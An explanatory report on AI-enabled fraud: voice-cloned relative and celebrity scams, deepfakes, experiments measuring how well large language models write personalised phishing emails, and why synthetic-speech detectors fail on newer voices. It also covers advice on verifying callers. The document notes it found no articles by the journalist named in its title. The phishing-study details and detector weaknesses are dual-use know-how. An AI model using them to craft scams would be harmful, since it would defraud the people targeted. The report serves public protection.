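# Isabel Rubio's El País reporting on AI-enabled scams, voice cloning and cybersecurity

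## Isabel Rubio's articles and the kinds of fraud they cover

Isabel Rubio writes about technology for the Spanish newspaper El País, including cybersecurity, voice cloning and scams that use artificial intelligence (AI). Searches found none of her articles on these subjects, so this section can't list them by date. The claims below come from other sources and should not be attributed to her. Most of the cases are Spanish and date from 2025 and 2026.

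Online fraud existed before AI, but AI has made it more sophisticated and harder to detect, according to the European Banking Authority's Spanish-language leaflet for consumers, *Estafas y fraudes financieros en la era de la inteligencia artificial* (2026). Its examples are false messages and websites, fake profiles of famous people, and AI-generated voices or videos that imitate bank staff, friends or relatives. Spain's central bank, Banco de España, lists automated phishing, deepfakes and impersonation by video or voice as harmful uses of AI in its slides for the public, *Deepfakes y fraudes basados en inteligencia artificial* (2026). It counts fraud protection among the good uses, because AI can also detect suspicious patterns of behaviour.

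### The basic terms

Social engineering is deceiving a person, rather than breaking into a machine, to get what an attacker wants. The Spanish bank BBVA illustrates it with emails about a suspended bank account, an undelivered package and a gift card the reader has supposedly won. Each has a link and a request for personal information. The attacker doesn't need a flaw in the victim's computer because the victim types the information in.

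Those emails are also phishing, meaning fraudulent messages that imitate a trusted sender to obtain money, passwords or access. Vishing is phishing by phone call or voice message, and smishing is phishing by SMS. *¿Por qué no debemos fiarnos de correos, SMS y llamadas*, an infographic for the public from Spain's National Cybersecurity Institute (INCIBE), describes all three as frauds in which criminals pose as trusted bodies to steal personal or financial information. None of them requires AI, since a stranger who phones in his own voice and pretends to work for the bank's security department is also vishing.

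Voice cloning uses AI and a recording of a person to produce new speech that sounds like them. In July 2025 someone used it to imitate the archbishop of Mérida-Badajoz, in western Spain, and ask for donations in his name. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development lists the case in a database as *AI-Generated Voice Deepfake Used to Scam Parishioners in Mérida-Badajoz* (2025). The entry classifies press reports and does not separately examine the audio. A person can also clone a voice, such as their own, without defrauding anybody.

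A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered by AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The term covers images and video as well as voice cloning. Manu Sánchez, a newsreader on the Spanish channel Antena 3, complained in June 2025 that fraudsters had cloned his voice and used his image in a video to promote a scam. The same database lists the case as *AI-Generated Deepfake Used to Defraud by Cloning Spanish TV Presenter’s Identity* (2025).

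In impersonation fraud, the criminal pretends to be a relative, a company, an official or a public figure. One common form in Spain is the "relative in trouble" scam. elDiario.es' *Aumentan las estafas por "familiares en apuros" en La Rioja* (2026) describes a case in La Rioja, in northern Spain, that began with a WhatsApp message and a cloned voice. The criminals took about €10,000, which has since been recovered. According to the US Postal Inspection Service's *Lo que debe saber para detectar estafas de impostores* (2026), a Spanish-language guide from the law enforcement arm of the US mail, most scams involve an impostor, and impostor scams are the type of fraud Americans report most.

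### Where the terms overlap

These categories overlap, and a single telephone call can fall under all of them. Phishing and vishing differ by channel, voice cloning and deepfakes are techniques, and impersonation is the deception itself. Social engineering is the general name for deceiving people in any of these ways.

One such call reached a woman from León in the spring of 2026. The caller sounded like Pablo Motos, who presents the television show El Hormiguero, and told her she had won a gift card from the programme. According to apd.cat's *An AI vishing scam impersonated Pablo Motos* (2026), criminals had produced the voice with AI. The call was vishing because it came by telephone, a deepfake because a real person seemed to say something he had not said, and impersonation fraud because the criminals were using his name. The woman grew suspicious and called 017, INCIBE's public helpline.

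Other cases fit only some of these labels. The Manu Sánchez video was a deepfake and an impersonation, but it was not vishing because it involved no telephone call. The stranger claiming to be from the bank's "security department" is vishing and impersonating, but without using a deepfake.

Some cases can't be classified with certainty. InSpain.news' *New AI-based voice fraud method uncovered by INCIBE in Spain* describes a woman who received a call in what sounded like her husband's voice. She found it strange and rang him on his usual number, and he told her he had not called. The call was therefore probably an impersonation. The couple later suspected that the voice had been cloned. There were no public videos of the husband from which a criminal could have copied his voice, but he had received several odd calls before, and the callers might have recorded him. Cloning is plausible, but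 the caller could also have been a human mimic, or the woman could have heard the voice she expected to hear.

### INCIBE, and who stands behind a warning

INCIBE took up the case of the husband's voice, and it is likely to appear in any Spanish reporting on this subject. Besides the 017 helpline, it offers the public a way to report fraud, guidance on making a formal complaint, and help removing ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay). It also publishes alerts, guides and online courses, including separate material for older people, minors and teachers. Its staff hear from people who have just had a suspicious call, so it is a good source of recent cases, but it is less useful for estimating how common the frauds are because it doesn't hear from people who don't notice them or don't tell anyone.

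INCIBE explained that AI tools can replicate a voice from a few seconds of recording, and that criminals might have used the earlier calls to the husband for this. It had also heard from other people who had received calls in a familiar voice. InSpain.news reported INCIBE's explanation and the couple's suspicion but did not confirm either, so it would be a mistake to cite its article as a finding that criminals had cloned the man's voice.

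A reporter can quote a warning without endorsing it. Gómez García (2026), a professor of signal theory at the University of Granada, makes his own claims in *Cuando un desconocido tiene la voz de quien más quieres*. He says much the same as INCIBE, that a few seconds of recording are enough to fake anyone's voice, and adds that the ear cannot tell the copy from the original. He is writing in his own field and under his own name, so he is responsible for any error. If a security company's spokesman said the same thing in an article by Rubio, the claim would be the spokesman's, unless she also made it in her own words.

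## How the frauds work and how common they are

### Cloned voices of relatives

Until a few years ago, nobody could copy a voice from a few seconds of recording. At the 1939 New York World's Fair, Bell Laboratories showed a talking machine that its operator played with a keyboard, a wrist bar and a pedal. Gómez García recounts that she needed about a year of practice to make it speak. In the 1990s engineers recorded one speaker for hours, cut the recording into fragments and joined them into new sentences, but listeners could hear that the pieces didn't quite match. By the mid-2010s AI could produce speech that people struggled to tell from a recording, but each system had to train on many hours of one person's transcribed speech. Only public figures and volunteers had recorded that much, so these systems couldn't copy anyone else's voice.

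Current voice-cloning systems first learn to speak from thousands of voices, then imitate a specific person. Three seconds of that person's speech are enough for a convincing clone, according to research that Gómez García cites.

Such a short sample is enough because the model has learned to separate the words from the voice. During training it receives a text and a brief sample of someone speaking, and it has to reproduce that person's own recording of the text. Because the words in the sample are different, the model has to take the words from the text and only the voice from the sample. After training on thousands of speakers, it has learned what nearly all of them have in common, such as which sounds go with which letters and how the pitch moves in a question. A sample from a new person therefore only needs to cover what is particular to that person, mainly pitch, timbre, accent and pace,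 and almost every syllable carries some of that. The model can then produce words in that voice that the person has never recorded.

A few seconds of cheerful speech don't show how a person sobs, so a voice-cloning model has to generate the sobbing from what it learned from other people. This makes one of the best-known American cases puzzling. On 20 January 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, in Scottsdale, Arizona, answered a call from an unknown number and heard what she took to be her fifteen-year-old daughter crying. A man demanded a million dollars. Four minutes later DeStefano learned that her daughter was safe with her father. She told the US Senate that she had recognised the crying as well as the voice. The criminals may have had an unusually good sample, or ordinary sobbing may have been close enough to convince a mother who already feared an accident. Her testimony doesn't establish which,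 and it doesn't rule out a human actor.

Scammers can run the "relative in trouble" scam without AI by texting a parent from an unknown number and claiming to be a child with a broken phone. The obvious check is to ask to hear the child's voice, but voice cloning defeats it. Gómez García describes a fixed sequence of an alarming message, a call in which a familiar voice confirms it, and an urgent request for money. The father in La Rioja first received a message saying that his daughter's phone had broken and that she was writing from another one. Then he heard her voice and transferred the money. The message had already explained the unfamiliar number, so he had little reason to be suspicious when he heard her.

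The recording can come from a WhatsApp voice message, a TikTok video or a fake telephone survey. INCIBE also warns about silent calls, but a survey is presumably a better source, because somebody who says "hello?" twice and hangs up provides very little speech. The odd calls to the husband in the INCIBE case may also have been attempts to record his voice, if anybody cloned it at all.

### AI-written phishing

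AI gives phishers realistic text, better targeting and automation, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). It also gives them translations with correct spelling and an appropriate regional tone. That matters in Spain, where clumsy Spanish has often exposed fraudulent emails written abroad. Researchers have run several trials to find out whether AI-written messages actually fool more people than human-written ones.

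The largest study to test personalised messages is *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its regular security training. They found public information online about 4,010 of the employees. Of these, 3,310 received a personalised email that AI had written using the results of a web search. Another 100 received a personalised email from a senior researcher, who spent five minutes reading about each target and two minutes writing. Everyone else got either a generic password-reset email written by a person or a generic survey invitation written by AI.

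| Type of email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Personalised, AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |

(Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for the personalised AI emails, which is the share of emails sent. The table uses emails delivered throughout.)

AI authorship made no visible difference to the generic emails, although the two messages also had different subjects. Czybik and colleagues say personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but that probably overstates the effect, because most of the generic emails went to a different group of people, employees with no public information about them. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 employees who did have public information, and the click rate in those groups ranged from 3.3% to 7.6%. Compared with those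 groups, AI personalisation came closer to doubling the rate.

The AI's emails weren't more effective when it had more information about the target. Employees with short or medium-length profiles clicked about 12% of the time, and those with the longest profiles about half as often. Czybik and colleagues found that the emails to this last group reused slightly less of the profile. These employees may also be more careful, although they were not significantly better at resisting the generic emails. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a survey experiment on phishing at work, suggests that extra detail can backfire because a message has to fit the recipient's job and a wrong detail can expose it as fake.

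The human researcher's emails were more than twice as effective as the AI's, but the AI was far cheaper, at about three cents per personalised email. The researcher took seven minutes per email, so writing to the same 3,310 people would have taken about 386 hours. A skilled human is still more dangerous to any single target, but AI makes it affordable to send personalised emails to people a human scammer would not have spent seven minutes on.

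In an earlier trial, AI phishing emails did about as well as those written by human experts. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, divided 101 people into four groups. In the control group 12% clicked, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct before sending. The journal version is recent, but the same results appeared in 2024 in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. If the groups were equal, each had about 25 members, and one person's click moved the rate by four points. The tie at 54% could therefore hide a sizeable difference in either direction, but the gap between 12% and 54% is too large to be explained by the small groups.

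Heiding had also tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model, the year before, and people wrote much better phishing emails than it did at the time. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), participants clicked on 30–44% of the GPT-4 emails, 69–79% of the emails people wrote using a set of rules for exploiting mental shortcuts, and 19–28% of generic emails.

Heiding's AI had caught up with human experts by 2024, but Czybik's was well behind them in a 2026 paper. The most likely explanation is that Czybik and colleagues deliberately imitated an attacker with moderate resources. They ran open models on their own computers and read only the first five search results for each person, and they call their result a conservative lower bound. The university had also warned its staff about phishing a week before the emails began, which would have lowered all four rates. Neither trial used the strongest models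 of late 2026, so both probably understate what AI can do now.

Other studies provide weaker evidence because they asked people for their opinions rather than counting clicks. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) had 25 people rank text messages written for them personally and mark the point at which they would click. They said they would click on 28% of GPT-4's messages and 21% of those written by students, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students were novices working under time pressure, which makes them a weak benchmark. Participants couldn't tell which messages AI had written. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI emails based on social media posts as less suspicious than real phishing emails from an industry collection. The AI emails were personalised, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect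 of AI from the effect of personalisation.

### Impersonation of companies and public figures

A shortage of recordings used to protect other people from voice cloning, but it never protected television presenters. In May 2025 a fraudulent advertisement used the voice and image of the Spanish presenter Emma García, who responded that it was her voice but it wasn't her. The OECD's *AI Deepfake Scandal* (2025) collects the press reports. Criminals can use one fake presenter to target everyone who sees the advertisement, whereas a clone of someone's daughter's voice can deceive only her family. Viewers know the presenter's face and voice well but have no private knowledge of her that would help them spot a fake.

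The request can also be ordinary, with no invented emergency. The criminals who cloned the voice of the archbishop of Mérida-Badajoz asked for donations, which parishioners might well expect from an archbishop. The archdiocese issued a public warning about the scam, and the OECD classed it as an incident that had already caused harm, rather than a possible hazard.

In investment fraud, the fake celebrity may only serve to attract victims. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes supposed investment clubs that use AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities and chief executives. The fraudsters then use AI to hold thousands of slightly different conversations with the people who respond, where previously somebody had to type every message.

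In the version aimed at companies, the criminal poses as the boss. The first known case of voice cloning for fraud was of this kind, according to Gómez García. In March 2019 a caller posing as the head of a British energy company's German parent asked the British company's director for an urgent payment to a Hungarian supplier. The director recognised the slight German accent and the melody of the voice, and sent €220,000 in less than an hour. The money went on to Mexico. The company's insurer told the story to the Wall Street Journal without naming either firm. The fraud relied on employees following instructions from above and paying suppliers, which companies need them to do every day.

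Some criminals want access to a company's systems instead of a payment. The FBI describes job applicants who disguise their voices in online interviews. Their lips may not match their words, or a cough may be heard but not seen. The FBI puts losses from AI-related employment fraud at almost $13 million in 2025. It says the usual aim seems to be to get into private computer networks, and a loss figure would leave out most of the damage from that.

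### How common the frauds are

The FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time in its report on 2025. It received 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. Losses from all complaints came to $20.9 billion, so the AI-related share was 4.3%. The shares differ a good deal between types of fraud:

| Type of fraud | AI-related complaints | All complaints | AI-related losses | All losses | AI share of losses |
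|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 72,984 | $632.0m | $8,649m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 24,768 | $30.3m | $3,047m | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | 23,159 | $19.0m | $929m | 2.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 191,561 | $10.3m | $216m | 4.8% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 32,424 | $7.1m | $798m | 0.9% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | 1,008,597 | $893.3m | $20,877m | 4.3% |

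Business email compromise is fraud through fake or hijacked business messages, such as a payment order from someone posing as the chief executive. The rows don't add up to the total because the table leaves out other types and the FBI's breakdown assigns a type to only about 13,500 of the AI-related complaints.

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. Scams that clone a relative's voice probably frighten people most, but they are among the least costly in the FBI's count. The FBI includes them under confidence and romance, as "distress" scams, and victims claimed just over $5 million in losses from them in 2025, about 0.6% of the AI-related total.

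Complainants aged 60 and over reported 39% of the AI-related losses, only slightly more than their 37% share of all losses.

The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it refers to AI. A victim who never noticed the AI won't mention it, and that must happen a lot with phishing. Only 803 of 191,561 phishing and spoofing complaints (0.4%) mention AI, but the people in the text-message study couldn't tell AI messages from human ones even when the researchers asked them to. The 0.4% therefore measures how often victims notice or suspect AI. These numbers also leave out people who never complain to the FBI.

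The label can also lead to overcounting. A fraudster who advertises an AI trading program may use no AI, but a complaint about him would still mention it. So would a complaint from someone who mistakes a human impersonator for a voice clone. Such errors could be common in investment fraud, which accounts for most of the money lost.

The FBI thinks the count is too low. AI-related investment losses were $632 million, while all investment losses exceeded $8 billion, and the FBI concludes from this that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't support it, because the same gap would appear if most investment fraudsters didn't use AI. There is also no trend to check it against, because the FBI didn't record the AI-related label in 2023 or 2024.

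Even a perfect count of frauds that used AI would not measure the losses that AI caused, because some victims would have believed a message from a human just as readily. In the Braunschweig trial, the generic AI email did no better than the password-reset email that a person wrote.

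## The advice to readers and the specialists who give it

Most advice about AI fraud covers either how to recognise a fake or how to check the identity of whoever is making contact. Checking identity is much more reliable because it doesn't depend on how convincing the fake is.

### Who gives the advice

Public bodies and security companies largely agree on what to do about a suspicious call. INCIBE's recommendations, as listed by InSpain.news, include ringing the supposed caller on a known number and agreeing a code word with family and friends. The European Banking Authority recommends both in a leaflet it published in January 2026 with the EU's insurance and securities markets authorities. In the Argentine newspaper La Voz, an expert from NordVPN, which sells privacy software, also recommends a family code. The security company ESET suggests that businesses have executives prove who they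 are on the phone with passwords or agreed questions. Espejo (2026), in *Las estafas con IA ya clonan la voz de tus familiares*, mainly advises Mexican readers to hang up and reach the person another way.

This agreement is only weak evidence that the advice works, since these organisations may be repeating one another.

The usual objection to quoting security companies is that they sell protection, so they gain when readers are alarmed. In *AI Voice Cloning* (2026), Trend Micro writes that victims lost over $5 million to "distress" scams in 2025 and that the old advice "isn't enough anymore". The FBI's count supports the $5 million figure, but that is a tiny share of the AI-related losses the FBI recorded, which a reader of the article would be unlikely to guess. Research supports the company's view of the old advice if that advice is to listen for a robotic voice, but hanging up and ringing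 back is just as useful against a better clone.

In the companies' defence, they see attacks early, and much of what they recommend is free. NordVPN doesn't sell code words, though it does get publicity from recommending them. ESET advises organisations to rely on people, processes and technology, and only the technology is an obvious sales pitch. So a company's commercial interest is a better reason to doubt its account of the size of the problem than to doubt its advice.

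La Voz reports that more than 19 billion calls worldwide were identified as spam in the first half of 2024, and that 7% were fraudulent. It then describes voice-cloning scams as very effective, but the call figures cover fraud of every kind, so they can't support that claim.

Public bodies and universities also pass on doubtful numbers. Banco de España credits the deepfake figures in its slides to deepstrike.io, a company's blog, so quoting the central bank for them would make them look more official than they are. *The Generalization Gap* (García Martínez-Echevarría, Palacios and colleagues, 2026), a study from Comillas Pontifical University in Madrid, opens with several alarming statistics about vishing. One is an "average annual" loss of $14 million "per vishing incident", which confuses a yearly total with the cost of one attack. Another is that business email compromise involving vishing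 cost Americans nearly $2.8 billion in 2024. The FBI's figure for all business email compromise in 2025 was only slightly higher, at $3.05 billion, so the $2.8 billion probably includes a lot of fraud that involved no phone call. These figures don't affect the study's own experiment.

### Listening for flaws

Organisations with nothing to sell can also give poor advice. UTN La Plata's *Deepfakes y estafas digitales* (2025), a leaflet from an Argentine university, lists forced pauses, a robotic tone and unnatural phrases as signs of a fake voice. The European Banking Authority also mentions a robotic tone in its leaflet, but it warns about speech with no pauses, so the two conflict on this point. According to ESET, fake voices can now include pauses and stutters.

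The European Banking Authority also warns that AI-generated speech can sound very natural, and that AI is making grammatical mistakes in official-looking documents harder to find. A robotic voice is still a good reason to hang up, but the absence of such signs doesn't show that a call or document is genuine. People who have learned to listen for a robotic voice may be more inclined to trust a clone that sounds natural.

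Experiments suggest that people are not very good at telling deepfake speech from real speech. García Martínez-Echevarría and colleagues cite a study of more than 500 people who correctly identified deepfake speech about 73% of the time, in both English and Mandarin. Guessing would give about 50% on a simple choice between real and fake. Hearing examples of deepfakes first improved people's results only slightly, so a leaflet describing a robotic tone is unlikely to teach them more.

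On a real call, people would probably do worse than 73%. The participants knew their task was to judge the speech, whereas a father who hears his daughter crying is thinking about her. Voice generators have also improved since the experiment.

Listeners do far worse when only a few words in a genuine recording are fake. In another experiment that García Martínez-Echevarría and colleagues cite, people identified such recordings correctly about 17% of the time. This technique is of little use in a live conversation, but criminals could use it to change only the amount or account number in a voice message.

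### Software that listens instead

A synthetic-speech detector might catch fakes that people miss. It typically converts a recording into an image of how strong each frequency is at each moment, and a neural network then checks the image for patterns that distinguish generated speech from human speech. This works well on the recordings that researchers have long used as a standard test. One detector reached an equal error rate of 2.19%, meaning it could be set to miss about 2% of the fakes while wrongly flagging about 2% of the real recordings.

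García Martínez-Echevarría and colleagues wanted to know whether detectors trained on those recordings would still work on newer voices. They trained four detectors on a 2019 collection of real and synthetic speech, using only clips of two to four seconds so that the detectors couldn't use length as a clue. Three learned to sort recordings into real and fake, each from a different kind of picture. The fourth learned a narrow description of real speech and treated anything outside it as fake, which ought to help with unfamiliar generators. They then tested all four on SONAR, a collection of speech from nine newer sources.

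All four detectors fell close to chance. The fourth did best, but not by enough to be much use. Some of the others appeared more accurate only because they labelled most speech as fake. A detector like that can score well on a collection of mostly fake speech, but on an ordinary phone it would flag nearly every call as fake.

The four detectors were retrained versions of designs from 2019 and 2020, so the best current products may be better, but newer detectors have also done badly in tests. *Perturbed Public Voices (P2V)* (2025) tested 22 recent detectors on speech that included background noise, deliberate distortion and clones made with techniques from 2020 to 2025. Detectors trained on existing datasets lost 43% of their performance, measured as an average of three standard scores. *Audio Deepfake Detectors vs. Real Fraud* (Gajewska, Martinek and Bartuzi-Trokielewicz, 2026) tested detectors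 on audio from real frauds, such as scam advertisements, and they also did poorly.

Some published scores also depend on information that nobody has during a real call. A detector gives each recording a number, and someone has to decide how high that number must be for the recording to count as fake. Researchers often choose this threshold using the test recordings, for which they already know the answers. Schäfer and Steinebach (2026), in *Reality Check*, fixed it in advance. On one widely used test, this lowered the F1 score from 91% to 65%. The F1 score combines the share of fakes a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On audio from social media, the score was about 53% even with a threshold chosen using the test recordings, and 51% with one fixed in advance.

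New training data does help. Detectors trained on the P2V recordings coped with the same noise and cloning techniques, and still worked on older collections. But developers would have to keep retraining them on new data. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) describes the problem as one of combinations, because a detector has to cope with every type of fake on every device and in every environment. With ten of each there are 1,000 combinations, and an eleventh type of fake adds another 100. Training data covers only some of these combinations, and criminals can use the others.

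Even a good detector would raise many false alarms, because most calls are genuine. Take an invented example in which a phone company checks 10,000 calls, of which 10 use a cloned voice. The detector catches 90% of the clones and wrongly flags 5% of the real calls:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned calls | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Real calls | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 509 | about 9,491 | 10,000 |

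Only 9 of the 509 alarms, fewer than 2%, are correct, so customers would soon learn to ignore them. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one real call in a thousand.

The same detector would be more useful if it checked only calls in which somebody urgently asked for money. Suppose there were 100 of these, including all 10 clones. The detector would still catch 9 clones and would flag only 4 or 5 real calls, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. But an urgent request for money is enough reason to hang up and check, even without a detector.

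Help Net Security's *Deepfake detection is losing ground to generative models* describes a proposal from the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, for detectors to look beyond the sound and examine whether the interaction makes sense, much as an interrogator would. The family in León did something similar without software when they received the fake Pablo Motos call. The callers had added background sound to make the call more believable, but the woman's husband remembered that the programme wasn't being broadcast from the studio that day, according to apd.cat.

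### Checking who is calling

Calling back works because a criminal who can fake an incoming call usually can't answer the return call. The European Banking Authority warns that the number shown on a fraudulent call may match the bank's real one, but if the customer hangs up and dials that number, the call should go to the bank. In the INCIBE case, the woman could check the call by ringing her husband, without having to decide whether the voice was a clone, a mimic or her imagination.

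In the "relative in trouble" scam, the story about the broken phone also gives the victim a reason not to ring the relative's usual number. It is worth ringing anyway, since the phone probably still works. If nobody answers, the victim can try the relative's partner, flatmate or colleague. INCIBE (2026) tells readers always to verify identity in this scam, which is safer than verifying only when something seems wrong. The father in La Rioja might never have felt any doubt, but he could have followed a rule of calling the old number whenever a request for money came from a new one.

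Panic is harder to plan for. Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in California, answered a call from a man who said a Mexican cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter and wanted $20,000. She then heard what sounded like her daughter pleading for help, as WSLS (2026) reported. The European Banking Authority's leaflet advises people to pause, end the call and verify. That is sensible if the caller claims to be from the bank, but a mother may feel that hanging up on a kidnapper would put her daughter in danger. If someone is with her, she could stay on the line while they ring the daughter, but the leaflet doesn't suggest this.

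A family safe word can help when the relative can't be reached, and it lets a parent test the caller without hanging up. It can also fail in several ways:

- The parent may be too frightened to ask for it.
- The caller may have an excuse, for instance that the daughter is crying too much to answer or that the kidnapper has taken the phone away from her.
- A criminal who has broken into the family's WhatsApp account may find the word there, so the family should agree it in person.
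- A real relative in real trouble may have forgotten it.

Because of the last possibility, a wrong answer should lead to another check, not an automatic refusal of help. The European Banking Authority's leaflet cites no evidence on how many families remember their word or think to use it in an emergency. The case for safe words therefore rests on common sense, but they take so little effort that the lack of a trial is a weak argument against them.

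Personal questions are a weaker substitute. Asking for the name of the family dog doesn't help if the name can be found on Instagram, and the European Banking Authority reminds readers that a caller who knows their personal details is not necessarily trustworthy. ESET's agreed questions avoid this problem if the answers are also secret.

INCIBE also advises people to search for their own personal information online and ask for its removal. This may reduce personalised phishing, but it is unlikely to prevent voice cloning, because very little speech is needed to clone a voice.

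None of this helps much with fake celebrities, because viewers can't ring a television presenter or agree a safe word with her. The gap is serious, since investment fraud accounts for most of the AI-related losses in the FBI's count. Viewers can, however, check the company that wants the money. The European Banking Authority recommends looking for official warnings, including on I-SCAN, an international list, and using the European securities regulator's register to see whether a cryptoasset provider is authorised. A new fraud may not be on any warning list yet, so finding no warning is less reassuring than finding an authorisation. Criminals also copy the websites of authorised companies, so the contact details should come from somewhere other than the advertisement.

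One of the leaflet's tips for checking websites, to look for the "s" in "https" to make sure that a link is safe, is weak. The "s" means that the connection is encrypted, so outsiders can't easily read what the visitor types. But a fraudster's website can be encrypted too, and the fraudster can still read what the visitor types there.

The European Banking Authority recommends that people who have already paid contact their bank immediately to try to stop or reverse the transfer, change all their passwords and report the fraud. It also warns that the criminals may return posing as the police or a financial regulator and offer to recover the money for a fee. Victims can check such a call by hanging up and ringing the police on a number they have found independently.
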